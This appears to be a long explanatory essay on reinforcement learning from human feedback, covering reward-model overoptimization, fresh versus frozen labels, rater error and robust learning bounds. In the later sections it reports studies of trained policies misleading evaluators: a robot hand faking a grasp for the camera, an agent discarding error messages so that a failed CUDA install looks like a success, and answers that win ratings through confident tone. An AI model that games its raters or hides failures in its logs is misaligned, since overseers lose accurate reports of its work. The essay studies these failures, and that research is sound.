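# Rater exploitation when fresh human feedback replaces a fixed reward model

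## How preference training works, and what counts as fresh feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a readable summary. Early applications were often control problems, and the method became famous with ChatGPT, released by OpenAI at the end of 2022. A language model first learns to continue text, then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then RLHF uses people's preferences to shape which of its possible answers it favours. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats RLHF as one of several training stages, alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a computer can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Human ratings matter most where no such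 check exists.

Suppose a user asks a model for a program that finds the cheapest route between two airports, and a reviewer has ten minutes to judge the result. The reviewer skims the code, runs it on two small route maps, gets the right answer both times and approves it. On a map with several thousand flights, the program returns a route that is not the cheapest.

The true reward, R*, is how good the program is, as established by an expert with no time limit or by a complete set of tests. The human rating, H, is the reviewer's verdict. In this example, R* is low and H is high. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The example uses the conditions of their programming task, which gave students ten minutes per program. In a pilot, the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

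### From comparisons to a trained policy

The standard account, found for instance in the survey *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), has three steps.

First, the developer samples two answers to the same request and a rater picks the better one. Comparisons are popular because telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. As Lambert points out, the better answer may still be a bad one. For example, a rater comparing two route-finding programs that both fail on large maps still picks one of them.

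Second, the developer fits a reward model to these choices. People are too slow to rate every output that training generates, so a neural network learns to predict what they would have preferred. Its score is the learned reward, r̂. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a request x and two outputs y₁ and y₂, the probability that a rater prefers y₁ is

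P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)])).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. Only gaps matter, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Fitting means adjusting the network until it assigns high probability to the raters' recorded choices (formally, minimizing the average of −log P over those choices). The network therefore learns the raters' habits as well as their good judgment. If reviewers approve programs that work on small maps, r̂ will tend to reward such programs.

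In the third step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself. In this setting the model goes by the name of policy, written π: a rule that gives each possible output a probability. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

average r̂(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the policy before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drift. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average, over outputs of the new policy, of the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy makes them than the old one did. It is zero when the two policies are identical. The symbol β is the optimization pressure, and a larger β means a stronger push towards highly rated outputs. The exact solution is short:

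π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r̂(x, y)).

If one program scores a point more than another, training at β = 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7, and training at β = 3 multiplies them by about 20. Real training only approximates this solution, but it shows that under the penalty, the policy changes the probabilities of programs the starting model could already have written, and a larger β changes them more.

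Symbols differ from paper to paper, and β is the most confusing. Lambert and many others use β for the weight on the penalty, which is 1/β in the formula above, so a larger β in their equations means a weaker push toward high reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) follows the convention used here. The three rewards also go by other names. Wen and colleagues write R^human for H and R^train for r̂, and other authors call r̂ a proxy reward or a preference model score.

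### Why a fixed reward model wears out

A reward model fitted only once is trained on just the kind of output that the starting model produced. If the better programs in the original comparisons also tended to have more comments, the reward model may learn to treat comments as a sign of quality. Training then favours programs with more comments, and later programs that are almost all comments, while r̂ keeps rising. Any reviewer would rate such a program poorly, but no one is reviewing the programs at this stage. This is called overoptimization, which means that the score keeps rising after what it was meant to predict has begun to fall.

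Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, attribute the reward model's loss of accuracy during training to a shift in distribution. The reward model is the best fit to human choices on the starting policy's outputs, but after the first update, training needs the best fit on the current policy's outputs. If no setting of the network reproduces human judgement exactly, the two fits differ, even with unlimited comparisons of the original outputs.

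Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they wanted, so they replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices for 100,000 pairs of outputs. They then optimized policies against these smaller models and tracked the gold model's score. For the optimization, they used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

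In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, simple curves fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but this β is unrelated to optimization pressure). The first curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. The researchers chose this curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the decline. In their set-up, the drift penalty only stopped the policy earlier along the same curve, though they warn that this finding may depend on the training settings.

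The gold model in this experiment stands in for H, and nothing in the experiment corresponds to R*. Gao and colleagues say that a mismatch between labels and what people actually want is a further problem that their set-up does not capture.

Experiments with real human labels show a similar pattern. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, split a set of crowdworkers' comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained policies against one of the two. Both models scored the policy's progress similarly up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the policy scored higher on the model it was trained against than on the held-out model. The test probably understates the problem, since two models fitted to ratings from the same source can share errors.

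In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived how much a policy can improve from a given number of comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K. Once K exceeds log M, further drift brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. They proved this in a simplified model, and the formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter model standing in for human raters. Leaving constants aside, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum achievable gain by only about 41%.

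Their proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs for comparison doesn't yet know which outputs are good. That assumption fails once developers return to the raters with outputs from a partly trained policy, as Gao and colleagues recommend. On Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, covering the same total distance d in k rounds, with a newly fitted reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the final gold score. This result is calculated rather than experimental, and it assumes that a and b stay constant from round to round and that the distances can be added together.

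### Frozen, refitted and live feedback

Fresh labels are human ratings of outputs sampled from the current policy. Training setups differ in whether they use fresh labels and, if they do, in the steps between a rating and a policy update.

With a frozen reward model, people rate one batch of outputs, and the r̂ fitted to those ratings is used for the whole training run. Refitting r̂ during training does not make the feedback fresh unless people also rate new outputs. Ackermann and colleagues, for example, consider new human comparisons too slow and costly, so they refit r̂ at intervals on the old ones, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is now more likely to produce.

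The second arrangement refits the reward model each round using fresh labels. Li, Oh and Li (2025) describe this loop in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*. Each round fits the reward model r̂ to all comparisons collected so far, then trains the policy against it. People label new pairs of outputs sampled from that policy, and these are added to the comparisons used in the next round.

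Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, gave an early and unusually full description of this loop. They started with about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of outputs from an early model, and 52,000 of outputs that a first reward model had selected as the best of several. Over about five weeks, they collected another 22,000 comparisons by showing crowdworkers outputs from newly trained policies, which they updated roughly weekly. In each round, they mixed new data with old and trained new reward models and policies on the mixture. They kept several versions in use at once because reinforcement learning makes a model's outputs less varied.

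To test whether the fresh data helped for reasons other than its quantity, they did two training runs with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the earliest data, and the other drew equally on all three collections. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the second run, so the origin of the comparisons mattered, at least by the standard of H, which crowdworkers' preferences measure. The later comparisons were also harder to predict, with the final reward model matching raters' choices 74% of the time on the earliest data and 67% on the newest. The refreshed reward model was still not fully reliable, since crowdworkers' ratings of the new policies did not match the scores it predicted.

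The third arrangement uses a user's thumbs up or thumbs down directly as the reward for an output. Lambert mentions Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, an algorithm designed for one-sided signals like these. Using the reaction directly avoids errors in the predicted reward r̂, but each output gets at most one noisy reaction, and most get none.

"Online" training often means only that the policy generates new outputs as it trains. A reward model fitted days or weeks earlier usually scores those outputs, so the term can suggest this third arrangement when it refers to the second. "On-policy" preference data is also a loose term. According to Lambert, it means data from the current family of models, not necessarily the latest version. Lambert describes a typical purchase of human comparisons as weekly batches over about six weeks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes RLHF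 in production as an ongoing process, in which developers update both the preference data and the reward models. Language models now supply many of the comparisons, and Lambert says the share that still comes from people in the latest systems is unknown.

The most detailed recent account of a deployed system is Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 successive versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, trained annotators compared replies in conversations drawn from users and internal testers and chose the more engaging one. Some replies came from other models or from deliberate rewriting, rather than from the newest model. The team fitted Bradley–Terry reward models to these choices and used one of them for reinforcement learning. Users' own reactions also reached the policy through learned models.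 Separate networks predicted whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, and the team ultimately used these predictions only to select training examples.

A refreshed reward model can still become unreliable before the next refresh, as happened with the twelfth version. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored the twelfth version's replies higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. When the team gave the new version to a random group of users, the share who engaged with it rose by only 0.05%, and the amount of engagement among those users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy into regions where the reward model was unreliable. They have since treated a win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

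## Which errors fresh labels remove and which they leave

New comparisons can correct a reward model like the one that misjudged the twelfth version of Meta's chat model, but they don't remove the annotators' own mistakes. Listing everything that can make a trained policy worse than the best possible one shows which parts of the gap more labels can reduce.

### Five parts of the loss

Let J*(π) be the average true reward of a policy's outputs, and let π* be the policy for which it is highest. Training produces some other policy π, and the loss is J*(π*) − J*(π). If E_π stands for an average over the outputs of π, the loss equals

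E_π*(R* − H) + E_π*(H − r̂) + [E_π*(r̂) − E_π(r̂)] + E_π(r̂ − H) + E_π(H − R*).

Everything except the first R* and the last one cancels out, so the equation holds whatever the raters and the reward model are like. In order, the five terms are:

- E_π*(R* − H), the amount by which raters undervalue the best policy's outputs. A reviewer who rejects a correct program because the code is hard to follow adds to it.
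- E_π*(H − r̂), the amount by which the reward model underestimates the ratings those outputs would get.
- E_π*(r̂) − E_π(r̂), the difference between the two policies in predicted reward. If training has found the policy with the highest average r̂, this is zero or negative.
- E_π(r̂ − H), the amount by which the reward model overestimates the ratings of what the trained policy writes, such as programs that are almost all comments.
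- E_π(H − R*), the amount by which raters overvalue what the trained policy writes. The reviewer who approves a route-finding program after trying two small maps adds to it.

Extrapolation error is a gap between r̂ and H on outputs unlike the training data, and evaluator error is a gap between H and R*.

Proofs about preference training usually have three terms here. For example, the proof in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) compares r̂ directly with the true reward, once for the best policy and once for the trained one. The middle term is the difference in predicted reward between the two policies. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that such theory commonly assumes all feedback comes from a single correct source. Without that assumption, the proof has to insert H between r̂ and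 R*, which splits each of the two error terms in two. Counting the drift penalty as part of J* changes only the middle term.

An error of the same size on every output does not add to the loss, because the two evaluator-error terms sum to the average of H − R* over the trained policy's outputs minus its average over the best policy's outputs. If a reviewer scores every output 0.1 too high, the 0.1 cancels. The loss comes from overrating some outputs more than others.

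### Three programs

Suppose a policy can write three route-finding programs, and let H be the share of reviewers who approve a given program. A is correct but hard to read. B is almost all comments and does not run. C is tidy and finds the cheapest route on small maps but not on large ones. The true reward is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one.

| Program | R* | H | r̂ at the start | r̂ after labels on B | r̂ after labels on C |
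|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| C | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Highest r̂ | | | B | A | C |

Training selects the program with the highest predicted reward, which at first is B. The loss, with terms in the order of the formula, is 0.30 + 0 − 0.20 + 0.85 + 0.05 = 1. Most of it comes from the reward model's overestimate of B. Once reviewers have rated B, its predicted reward drops to 0.05, training selects A, and the loss falls to 0.

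When reviewers then rate C, its predicted reward rises from 0.50 to 0.80 and training moves to C. The reward model now exactly predicts how reviewers rate all three programs, and the loss is 1 again (0.30 + 0 − 0.10 + 0 + 0.80). Over the three stages, the true value went from 0 to 1 and back to 0, while approval rose from 0.05 to 0.70 to 0.80. A developer who sees only approval would count the last step as an improvement.

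Trained policies keep some variety, so a policy that mostly writes A can still give reviewers a C to rate, which it could not do if it wrote only A. In the exact solution for the policy given earlier, with equal starting probabilities and β = 10, the policy writes B 87% of the time at first. After reviewers label B, it writes A 88% of the time and C 12%, so reviewers soon see C. After they label C, it writes C 73% of the time. Over these three stages, average true reward goes from 0.12 to 0.88 to 0.27, and average approval goes from 0.14 to 0.71 to 0.77.

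The reviewers in this example are very wrong about C. When errors are smaller, the possible loss is smaller too. If r̂ matches H everywhere, H is never more than ε away from R*, and training finds the highest-rated policy, the loss is at most 2ε. For example, if raters are never off by more than 0.05, the loss is at most 0.10. But the raters' error has to stay within ε for every output that training could find, including kinds of output that no one has yet seen.

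### What new labels can reach

Fresh labels directly reduce E_π(r̂ − H), the reward model's overestimate of the current policy's outputs. Ackermann and colleagues instead give more weight to some of the old comparisons, a step that fresh pairs don't need. A pair's weight is how many times likelier the current policy is to produce that pair than the starting policy was. If both answers have become ten times likelier, the weight is 100. Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight and shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons, so with a largest weight of 100, keeping the bound where it was would take about 10,000 times as many old comparisons.

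Fresh labels leave some error if no setting of the network can reproduce the raters' verdicts. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learner that receives a noisy numerical score for each output. Even the best setting of its reward model is wrong by up to ζ on some outputs. The paper's upper bound on total loss over T rounds contains a term proportional to β × T × ζ², so the bound allows some loss in every round, however long training lasts. The term would remain even with perfect raters, because it comes from the network's limits.

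The reward model's underestimate of the best outputs, E_π*(H − r̂), is harder to correct with fresh labels because the current policy may rarely write those outputs. Suppose a fourth program, D, is correct and easy to read. Reviewers would approve it 95% of the time, but the reward model predicts 0.30 and the policy writes it once in 100,000 attempts. About 82% of the time, a round of 20,000 labelled outputs would contain no example of D, and the reward model would continue to undervalue it.

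Relying on the policy's own randomness to find such outputs is called passive exploration. Li and colleagues cite a theoretical result that the number of labels it needs can grow exponentially with optimization pressure. According to *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025), active exploration had a related problem under the Bradley–Terry model, where all the known bounds on the number of labels grew exponentially with the range of the rewards. Part of the difficulty is that comparisons between very unequal outputs carry little information. An output five points better wins 99.3% of the time and one ten points better wins 99.995% of the time, so it takes hundreds of comparisons to tell the two cases apart.

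A common remedy is an exploration bonus, which raises the reward of outputs that the reward model has little data on. Li and colleagues proved that one popular form of the bonus has no effect under the usual KL penalty, because training arrives at the same policies with or without it. The calculation behind that bonus keeps the policy close to the starting model, so the bonus favours outputs that the starting model already produces often. Their corrected version gives a larger bonus to outputs that the starting model rarely produces. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead builds the bonus from the comparisons already collected.

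Exploration can show reviewers C as easily as D. Here it leads to D, the better program, because reviewers rate D at 0.95 and C at 0.80. If they rated D at 0.75, exploration would still lead to C, even if it covered everything the policy could write.

### Random and systematic error

More labels help with random rater error. Suppose a share q of raters' choices is reversed by accident. Someone who would prefer the first output with probability p then records that preference with probability q + (1 − 2q) × p. As long as q is below one half, this is above 50% whenever p is, so the errors don't change which output is chosen more often. But they do increase the number of comparisons needed to detect a slight preference, by a factor of about 2.8 if a fifth of choices are reversed.

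Systematic error pushes many raters the same way, so a larger panel can be wrong more often. If each reviewer has a 60% chance of preferring C, the worse option, to A, a panel of 11 picks C by majority vote about 75% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so about 98% of the time.

There is some evidence that real preference data contain errors of this kind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those raters had only added random noise around the same average as everyone else, removing them should have left the averages roughly unchanged. The remaining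 raters may not have been closer to the truth, since consistent raters can share a mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that changes in a rater's state during a session also distort labels systematically, and that the distortion persists through reward modelling and later training.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that, without further assumptions, no analysis of the ratings can separate what people value from the mistakes they make. The paper describes a person as a reward function together with a planner, a rule that turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Even someone who knew exactly what the person would do in every situation could explain it with any reward function by choosing a suitable planner. For example, a person who picks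 C might want a program that works on large maps and fail to check whether C does, or might care only about small maps and have chosen perfectly.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simpler explanation, the usual scientific answer, does not help to separate a person's goals from their biases. Any reasonable account of the two can be reversed, so that the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it in exactly the opposite way, and the reversed account predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple. Some degenerate accounts are simpler still, such as one in which the person wants nothing and happens to act that way. Choosing between these accounts requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone cannot supply.

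The theorem applies when behaviour is the only evidence. A developer who can run a complete set of tests on some programs has other evidence, and may learn from it how reviewers tend to err. *Human irrationality* (2021), which analyses how robots infer what people want, reports that wrongly assuming people are rational could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour altogether. When the robot had a correct model of their irrationality, people's errors gave it additional information about their goals.

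### What robust methods assume

Several methods try to learn the right reward from data with wrong labels. Their guarantees require that wrong labels be rare or become rarer.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) adds a separate correction, δ, to each comparison, so the gap r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) + δ. The paper's method, R³M, fits the scores and corrections together and penalizes any nonzero δ. A comparison that contradicts the others therefore gets a large δ and has less influence on the scores.

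With n comparisons, s of them wrong, and m combinations of request and output to score, the squared error of the fitted reward is provably at most a constant times s/n + m/n. This bound approaches zero as n grows if the number of wrong labels stays fixed, for example at 100. If 1% of labels are wrong however many are collected, s/n stays at 0.01 and the bound never reaches zero.

Results were similar in simulated robot control. In one test, the researchers reversed the labels of the pairs with the largest true difference. With about 6% of pairs reversed, a four-legged robot trained with R³M reached 92% of the return it got when trained on the true reward, against 88% with ordinary fitting. With a quarter of pairs reversed, the figures were 26% and 21%. R³M helped in both cases, but it recovered little of the return lost to the more frequent errors.

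R³M detects wrong labels by their disagreement with the general pattern. If 60% of reviewers wrongly prefer C to A, the fitted reward favours C, and R³M applies its largest corrections to the correct labels, those that prefer A.

Other results concern regret, the total loss over all rounds of training. The average loss per round approaches zero if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, but not if regret grows in proportion to it.

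Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, let an adversary reverse up to C labels over K rounds, with one comparison per round. (This C is a number of labels and has nothing to do with program C.) When the goal is the ordinary average reward, their upper bound on regret is roughly

(d/κ) × (√K + C),

where d is the number of features that determine the reward and κ measures how sharply preferences respond to differences in it. The √K part is the cost of learning from noisy comparisons, and C is the cost of the reversed labels. Leaving d and κ aside, if 1% of labels are wrong, both parts are 100 after 10,000 rounds. After a million rounds the noise part is 1,000 and the other is 10,000. Per round, the cost of noise has fallen from 0.01 to 0.001, while the cost of wrong labels is still 0.01.

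Errors matter more when the goal is to avoid rare bad outcomes. If performance means the average over the worst fraction α of cases, the noise part of the bound grows by a factor of 1/√α and the wrong-label part by 1/α. For the worst 1% of cases, the noise part grows 10-fold and the wrong-label part 100-fold.

The algorithm limits the damage from wrong labels by giving less weight to comparisons where its estimates are very uncertain, because a wrong label does the most harm where there are few others to offset it. In simulations with 6,000 rounds and 20 reversed labels, this weighting roughly halved the regret compared with an otherwise identical method that weighted all comparisons equally. It also discounts labels most heavily on unfamiliar outputs, where fresh labels are most informative.

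In *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on regret that no algorithm can beat when people's errors shrink as they gain experience. The error at round t is at most proportional to t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. Worst-case regret over T rounds is then at least proportional to the larger of √T and T^ρ, even if the algorithm knows ρ.

Errors that shrink as fast as 1/√t (ρ = 0.5) do not change the rate at which regret grows. At ρ = 0.75, ignoring constants, regret after 10,000 rounds is at least 1,000, compared with 100 for perfect feedback. At ρ = 1, the errors need not shrink at all, and the loss continues in every round. Cheng and colleagues base their assumption that errors shrink on studies of people who learn their own preferences better as they use a system. The assumption fits less well for a reviewer who never finds out which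 approved programs later failed.

### A budget for imperfect raters

Shi and colleagues allow for several sources of feedback, such as annotators, experts and AI models, each of which can err in its own way. In each of K rounds, M sources compare an output of the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the current policy's output with probability p*, and a given source prefers it with probability p. That source's imperfection is the sum of the absolute differences between p and p* over all rounds. They assume this sum is at most ω for every source.

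With K rounds, M feedback sources and cumulative imperfection ω, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the larger of √(K/M) and ω, ignoring constants and logarithms. One algorithm achieves √(K/M) + ω when the effects of the policy's actions are already known. More sources therefore reduce the regret from noise but not the regret from imperfection. With 10,000 rounds and 25 sources, imperfection adds more regret than noise once ω exceeds 20, which is an average deviation of only 0.2 percentage points per comparison.

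A simple case shows why ω is unavoidable. Suppose there are two possible outputs. The ideal judge prefers one of them to the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/K and is indifferent between the other and the reference. All M sources answer by tossing a fair coin. Their imperfection is at most ω, since they are wrong by ω/K and only when the policy produces the better output. Their answers contain no information about which output is better, however many sources there are, so an algorithm can do no better than guess. Averaged over the two possibilities, it loses ω/2.

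Treating imperfect labels as merely noisy can be much worse. Shi and colleagues constructed a case in which a standard algorithm that does this has regret of at least the smaller of ω × √K and K. With ω = 10 and K = 10,000, that lower bound is 1,000, compared with 110 for their algorithm with a single source. The standard algorithm underestimates the uncertainty in a biased estimate and keeps acting on it.

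The limit ω must hold for any sequence of policies the algorithm might choose, which is a demanding condition for human raters. Suppose reviewers prefer program C to the reference 80% of the time, when an ideal judge would do so 10% of the time. Each round in which the policy writes C counts 0.7 toward the limit, so 10,000 such rounds count 7,000. For raters with a fixed blind spot, ω is therefore proportional to K. Shi and colleagues state that in this case no method can guarantee that the average loss per round approaches zero.

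The algorithms also require a limit on how bad the feedback could be. Ni and Lai's takes an upper limit on the number of reversed labels, and Shi and colleagues' takes one on ω. If the true ω is higher than the limit, the only remaining guarantee is that regret cannot exceed K, which is true of any algorithm. It may be impossible to estimate the right limit from the ratings. In the coin-tossing case, the labels look the same as they would if the raters were perfect and both outputs were just as good as the reference.

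## What human evaluators cannot see or do not check

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's comparisons of short video clips. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it appeared on screen to be grasping it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post accompanying the research paper, gives this as an example of a policy that tricks its evaluators.

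*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes collecting fresh human comparisons throughout training. The clips being compared lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, some policies exploited gaps in the reward model. In the video game Pong, one policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies.

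New comparisons can correct the Pong failure because anyone watching can see that nobody scores. They would not have corrected the robot hand, because every new clip showed what looked like a grasp. OpenAI solved that problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped evaluators judge depth.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for rater error by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This accounts for occasional slips, but not for an image that misleads every rater in the same way. They also removed the usual penalty for large torques (turning forces in a robot's joints) from the simulated tasks, because a person watching a video can't see torque. Limiting torque would be harder to give up on a real robot that needs to last.

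### Judging by what seems to have happened

A rater who sees only part of an episode has to guess the rest. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this guess mathematically. An AI system passes through a sequence of states, and each state produces something the rater can observe, such as a line in a log. Different sequences can produce the same log. The rater assigns a probability to each sequence that could have produced it, and H is the average true reward of those sequences, weighted by these probabilities. When comparing two logs, the rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with H in place of r̂.

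This hypothetical rater has exactly the right goals and reasons consistently about their value. Lang and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad. If each state always produces the same observation, unlimited comparisons make r̂ equal to H, apart from a constant that has no effect. Extrapolation error is then zero, and training selects the policy with the highest average H.

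Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the rater overestimates a policy's episodes, counting zero for any episode that the rater doesn't overestimate. Let E⁻ be the average underestimate, counted in the same way. For any policy,

average H = average R* + E⁺ − E⁻.

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing a policy with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy has a higher E⁺ than the reference and a higher average H.
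- Overjustification: the policy has a lower E⁻ than the reference and a lower average R*.

With deceptive inflation, a policy gains approval by making raters too optimistic, whether or not it intends to deceive them. With overjustification, a policy gives up something of value to show that it did well. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor reporting on last week's work, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

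The main theorem still assumes that each state always produces the same observation. Suppose π_H gets the highest possible average rating but is not truly best, and π* is truly best but does not get the highest rating. Then π_H must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof follows almost directly from the equation above. π_H has a higher average H than π* and a lower average R*, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which requires a higher E⁺, a lower E⁻ or both. A higher E⁺ together with the higher rating is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower true reward is overjustification. More labels would not help, because the theorem already assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly.

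### A hidden installation error

In one of the paper's examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, software that lets programs use a graphics card for general computation. The rater sees only a log. After installing the drivers, the agent can install CUDA normally, install it with a command that discards error messages, or stop. The drivers are worth 1 point and a successful CUDA installation another 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r points.

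Suppose r is 5 and the installation succeeds half the time. Suppose also that when the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried to install CUDA.

| What happened | What the log shows | R* | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
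| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers installed | −9 | −1 |
| CUDA not attempted | Drivers installed | 1 | −1 |

The −1 in the last two rows is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9). An agent that logs errors normally has an average true reward and an average rating of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5. An agent that hides errors has an average true reward of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−9) = 1, but its average rating is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−1) = 5. Training therefore selects the agent that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, with E⁺ rising from 0 to 4.

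Hiding errors gets the higher rating whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5/(5 + r), which is 50% in this example. Lang and colleagues also trained agents with synthetic raters in a simulation of the example, and the agents' behaviour switched at exactly the predicted threshold.

A more suspicious rater can cause the opposite problem, called overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only 20% of the time, so the best choice is to stop after the drivers, for a true reward of 1. If the rater puts the chance of a hidden failure at 80%, stopping gets a rating of −7. Attempting the installation with normal logging gets −1, which is also its true value. Training then teaches the agent to take this bad gamble because stopping would look like a cover-up.

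The rater in these examples doesn't know how the agent usually behaves. A rater who knew exactly which policy had produced the log, and who reasoned perfectly, would give ratings that were right on average. For instance, knowing that this agent always attempts the installation, they would infer a hidden failure from a log that mentions only the drivers. Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

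The researchers also tried giving the learning algorithm a correct model of what raters see and believe. This led to the best policy in three of four small settings where ordinary training had failed. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent discards error messages, so the ratings determine only the average of the rewards for those two cases. A reward function that gives a huge reward for installing successfully with error messages turned off could therefore fit the ratings as well as the true one. The theory predicted a similar ambiguity in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed that success to luck. The method also requires knowing raters' beliefs, which can differ between raters.

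### Errors with everything in view

Lang and colleagues' rater makes good use of limited evidence, but real raters also misjudge the evidence they have. A policy can exploit such a mistake if the mistake depends on something the policy can vary, such as tone or agreement with the user. If raters misread some answers at random, the policy can't earn extra reward by changing its wording.

Lack of time has much the same effect as a missing part of the log, as with the reviewer who had ten minutes for a route-finding program. Raters may also check less than they could. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people who evaluated language models' answers relied heavily on skimming and matching keywords, and had difficulty detecting logical contradictions. When the models could not provide accurate information, they often substituted a related event or a generic procedure without indicating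 that the requested information was missing. Evaluators rarely penalized this, so training a policy on their ratings would do little to discourage it.

Raters also respond to confident wording. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several language models to answer in either an assertive or a cautious tone. Crowdworkers marked the errors they found, and the researchers carefully checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the answers were assertive. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

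A separate group scored overall quality, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. Part of this correlation may arise because good answers come across as more confident. In a related experiment, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. This is consistent with models learning raters' bias toward assertiveness during training, but the models also differ in many other ways.

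Asking raters to score accuracy separately may not solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included answers that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the request. The researchers suspect that raters' overall impression of an answer influences their more specific judgments.

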